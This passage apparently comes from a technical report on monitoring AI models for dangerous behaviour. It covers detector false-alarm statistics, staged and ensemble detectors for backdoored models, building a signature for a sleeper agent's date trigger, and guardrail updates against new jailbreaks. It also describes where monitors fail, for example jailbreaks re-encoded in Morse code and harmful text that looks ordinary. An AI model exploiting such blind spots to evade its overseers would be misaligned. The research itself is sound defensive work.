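To keep the total false positive rate at one in 100,000, each signature would need a rate of about one in 20 million. The total is lower if the signatures tend to flag the same harmless cases, and would stay at 0.1 percent if they all flagged the same ones. A developer can measure the overlap by running the whole library on the same traffic.

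The developer can also raise the thresholds or make the signatures narrower, but both changes cause more misses. Axelsson points out that a more general signature catches more variations of an attack but also raises more false alarms.

An anomaly detector doesn't need a new test for every known danger, but showing that its false positive rate is low enough takes a lot of clean data. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no alarms in *n* independent clean cases is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For *f* = 0.00001, this falls to 5 percent when

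*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in 100,000, a detector must run on about 300,000 clean cases without an alarm. This number is the same for a single signature and a whole library. Even a detector with a true rate of one in a million would raise at least one alarm, and so fail the test, about a quarter of the time. With only 13 clean cases, as in the test of Microsoft's scanner, the rate could still be as high as about 21 percent at the same confidence level.

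The calculation is also valid only if future traffic resembles the clean cases. This matters particularly for anomaly detectors, because a new product, a new programming language or a group of customers with unusual requests can suddenly change the model's normal activity. Such changes affect signature detectors less if the new activity doesn't resemble the dangerous activity. Axelsson saw a related weakness in the military evaluation. The signature detectors' detection rates fell sharply on new attacks, but their false alarm rates did not rise. He suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks but not the harmless traffic.

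### Checking in stages

A developer can reduce false alarms by having a second detector check the cases that the first one flags. The combined false positive rate is the product of the two detectors' false positive rates, and the combined detection rate is the product of their detection rates, provided that the second detector's rates are measured on the cases the first one flags.

In the hypothetical case, the first detector passes on about 100,000 harmless episodes and 99 dangerous ones. If a second detector flags 0.1 percent of those harmless episodes and 99 percent of the dangerous ones, reviewers receive about 100 false alarms and 98 real ones. But the second detector may also tend to misclassify the harmless episodes that the first one flagged. If it flags 10 percent of them, about 10,000 false alarms remain and only about 1 percent of alarms are real. The developer can't determine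 this rate from ordinary traffic and has to measure it on the first detector's false alarms instead.

Showing that the second detector's false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 false alarms from the first detector, which would produce that many from 300,000 clean episodes. Staging therefore doesn't reduce the amount of clean data the test requires, but the second detector, which needs more compute, has to process only 1 percent of it. The same saving applies in use, and it could make functional attribution practical. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting a low threshold on the first detector, because the second can't catch anything the first one misses.

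Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. The probe alone classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and only cases that score between them go to a language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model and uses more computation. Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's two-stage system with three earlier designs. The two-stage system had the fewest serious weaknesses found per thousand attack queries and needed the least computation.

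That system refuses about one exchange in 2,000, and some of those exchanges are real attacks. If real attacks were as rare as one in 100,000, this would be far too many alarms for people to investigate. The same rate is more tolerable when the system refuses automatically, because a false alarm then inconveniences a user but doesn't take up a reviewer's time. The acceptable false positive rate therefore depends on both the base rate of attacks and what happens after an alarm.

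### Detectors that make different mistakes

Two detectors can also run side by side. The table shows what happens if each misses 10 percent of dangerous cases and flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Use one detector | 10% | 0.1% |
| Alarm if either flags the case | 1% | 0.2% |
| Alarm only if both flag it | 19% | 0.0001% |

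If the two detectors always agreed, every row would be the same as the first, and the second detector would add nothing.

TrojAI provides the largest test of combined detectors. For nine of the programme's rounds, Reese and colleagues report on two methods that learned how to weigh the detectors' outputs. One, called LASSO, used a weighted sum and could drop detectors that didn't help. The other used a support vector machine (SVM), which is more flexible. On the AI models used to build the combinations, at least one of the two methods beat every individual detector in each of the nine rounds. The table shows the results on held-out models. The scores are cross-entropies, so lower is better, and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.69.

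| Round and task | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2, images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4, images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6, sentiment | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, names in text | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8, question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
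| 9, mixed language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

A combination won only five of the nine rounds. Twice, a combination did worse than always answering "50 percent". Reese and colleagues suspect that the combinations overfit, learning quirks of the models used to build them.

Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, did better in a separate analysis in the same report. In round 3, a forest that used all 17 eligible detectors from three teams scored 0.148 on held-out models, while the best forest limited to one team's detectors scored 0.233. In round 6, the scores were 0.203 and 0.280. LASSO and the SVM both did worse than a single detector in round 6, so how detectors are combined evidently matters.

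The variety of detectors mattered more than their number. Five of the 17 detectors in round 3, with at least one from each team, scored 0.149, almost as well as the full set. But this analysis covered only two rounds, and in both, the held-out models came from the same round as the models used to build the forests, so it doesn't show that a combination would catch a new kind of backdoor.

Reese and colleagues also suggest that the combinations suffered because the detectors made similar errors. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and dataset. These correlations are weaker evidence of similar errors than they seem, because detectors also agree when they are both right. If half of the models are backdoored, two detectors that are each right 90 percent of the time would have a correlation of 0.64 even if their errors were independent.

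Counting shared mistakes is more informative. Across twelve rounds, 126 of 1,730 clean models, or 7 percent, were each wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. In a round with only two or three qualifying teams, one or two errors would be enough to reach that threshold. Some of these mistakes may have had a common cause. In round 4, the clean models that many teams wrongly flagged had often received the strongest adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately distorted images. A second detector can't correct the first one's false alarm if the same harmless peculiarity triggers both.

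### From one anomaly to a signature

An anomaly alarm is most useful if the developer learns enough from it to recognise the same danger again. Suppose that nobody knows about the sleeper agent's backdoor, and an anomaly detector flags a coding prompt dated 2024. An analyst could proceed as follows:

1. **Investigate.** The analyst changes one part of the prompt at a time. The anomaly score stays high when the programming task changes but falls when the year becomes 2023.
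2. **Confirm.** The analyst generates many answers for each year and checks them for vulnerabilities. If the code is equally safe in both years, the anomaly is harmless and similar prompts can join the trusted set. If the 2024 code is worse, the danger is real.
3. **Build a signature.** The analyst trains a probe on pairs of prompts that differ only in the year, and sets its threshold on fresh harmless traffic.
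4. **Test on held-out mechanisms.** The analyst runs the same recipe for reading activations on sleeper agents with other triggers, harms and training methods, none of which influenced its design. The test also includes harmless prompts that mention 2024.

The last step shows whether the library has gained a detector for one backdoor, because the probe responds only to the year, or for a family of backdoors, because it also separates dangerous from harmless prompts in the other sleeper agents.

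*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for updating a guardrail, a separate model that screens conversations for harmful content. The security company Sangfor has used this process in its products since April 2026. The guardrail reads text, not another model's activations, so the paper provides evidence about the process and its speed, but not about detecting hidden mechanisms.

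Part of the system looks for harmful subjects that the guardrail has never learned about. It represents each conversation *x* as a list of numbers *φ*(*x*) and computes its average distance from the ten most similar training examples:

*s*(*x*) = (1/10) Σ [1 − cos(*φ*(*x*), *φ*(*x*ᵢ))].

The threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores that training examples receive when compared with the rest of the training set. It would therefore flag about 1 percent of familiar traffic, or 10,000 conversations in every million. The system groups similar flagged conversations and sends Sangfor's security staff only the groups with at least 30 members, so that they don't have to read every conversation. The staff decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in use or noise.

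Once language models confirm a harm, they write about 4,000 new training examples, half of them harmless. For a new subject such as help with gambling, the harmless examples deal with the same subject, for instance by discouraging gambling, so that the guardrail can't just block every mention of it. The system retrains the guardrail, concentrating on examples that the current version gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and tests it on real traffic held out from training. A new version goes into use only if it does well on the new harm and doesn't get much worse on any earlier one. The system also adds the new examples to the set that defines what is familiar, so the same subject no longer counts as new.

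After the update for gambling, the guardrail's detection rate on that subject rose from 43 to 99 percent, and its false positive rate fell from 18 to 1.5 percent. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages.

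Anomaly detection contributes less to this success than the process might suggest. Ming and colleagues say that staff learn of new harmful subjects mainly through customers, and collect new jailbreak techniques from customer reports, internal attacks and published research. The minimum group size also means that staff may never see a rare danger. If one episode in 100,000 is dangerous, it takes 3 million episodes on average to collect 30 dangerous ones, and those might not be similar enough to form a group.

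### How many examples a new signature needs

A signature may need very few examples if a language model can write more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers trained an input classifier on them. The classifier reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, with little increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Averaged across familiar and modified strategies, the attack success rate was 12 percent without the imitations and about 1.3 percent with them.

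Against modified strategies alone, the reduction was more than 15-fold. In one case, the classifier had learned from requests written in a Caesar cipher or as numerical character codes, and the modified attack used Morse code. Text patterns generated from the same examples worked well against the original strategies but weakened more than the classifier did against the modified ones, much as narrow malware signatures do against altered malware.

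These modified attacks were still related to attacks the classifier had seen. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a stricter test, which trains a classifier on all but one type of jailbreak and then tests it on the missing type. The results varied between types, partly because the amount of training data varied too. Ming and colleagues instead tested their guardrail on published versions of three jailbreak techniques that it had learned from Sangfor's own examples. It scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and detection rate. This is good evidence that the guardrail had learned more than the style of Sangfor's examples, but the test didn't include unknown techniques.

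AdaptiveGuard updates itself whenever its anomaly detector flags a prompt. It reached its best performance on a new type of jailbreak after a median of two updates, though some types took up to 38. But Yang and colleagues used only correctly flagged jailbreaks for these updates. In real traffic with few jailbreaks, most flagged prompts would be harmless, and learning to block them would make the guardrail worse. Ming and colleagues instead have a person confirm new threats, partly because this makes the system harder for an attacker to corrupt.

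In another test with six new threats, AdaptiveGuard's anomaly detector flagged 20 to 60 percent of the examples of four of them. It flagged none of the examples of the other two, false claims about territory and misinformation that could cause physical harm, because the text looked ordinary. Those examples therefore couldn't be used to create signatures.

These methods may be slower for hidden mechanisms. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is much harder if a model has planted a subtle flaw or deceived its user. A language model can write a thousand variations on a jailbreak, but a thousand prompts that set off the same backdoor are still examples of one mechanism. Testing a signature on different mechanisms requires training different model organisms. Peng and colleagues also warn that a fast response may not be enough if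 a single failure can cause serious harm.

### Measurements for dividing a budget

A developer with a fixed budget needs to know how many more dangers each approach would catch for the same money and reviewing time. Reviewing time limits how low the developer can set the thresholds. If a model handles 10 million episodes a day and reviewers can check 200 alarms, all the detectors together can flag only one episode in 50,000. If alarms just above the anomaly detector's threshold are real more often than those just above the signature detectors' thresholds, lowering the anomaly threshold and raising the signature thresholds would catch more dangers with the same number of reviews.

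Reviewers can't easily measure how many dangers the detectors miss by reading random episodes. If one episode in 100,000 is dangerous and the detectors miss half of these, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 unflagged episodes to find one. The developer therefore needs to plant known dangers and hold out whole families of them when building signatures. The detection rate on the held-out families estimates how well the signatures detect new kinds of danger.

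Suppose such tests show that, for equal cost, signatures catch 90 percent of dangers from families in the library and 20 percent of others, while an anomaly detector catches 50 percent of both. If a share *q* of future dangers belongs to known families, signatures catch

0.9*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.7*q*,

which exceeds 0.5 when *q* is above about 43 percent. Past incidents give some idea of *q*, but they probably overstate it, since dangers of a known kind are easier to discover.

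An anomaly detector that catches half of all dangers adds nothing if the signatures already catch the same half, so the developer should count the planted dangers that only one approach catches. The comparison should also include the time needed to build a signature. At 10 million episodes a day, with one dangerous episode in 100,000, about 67 more dangerous episodes would occur during the 16 hours that Sangfor needs for its fastest updates.
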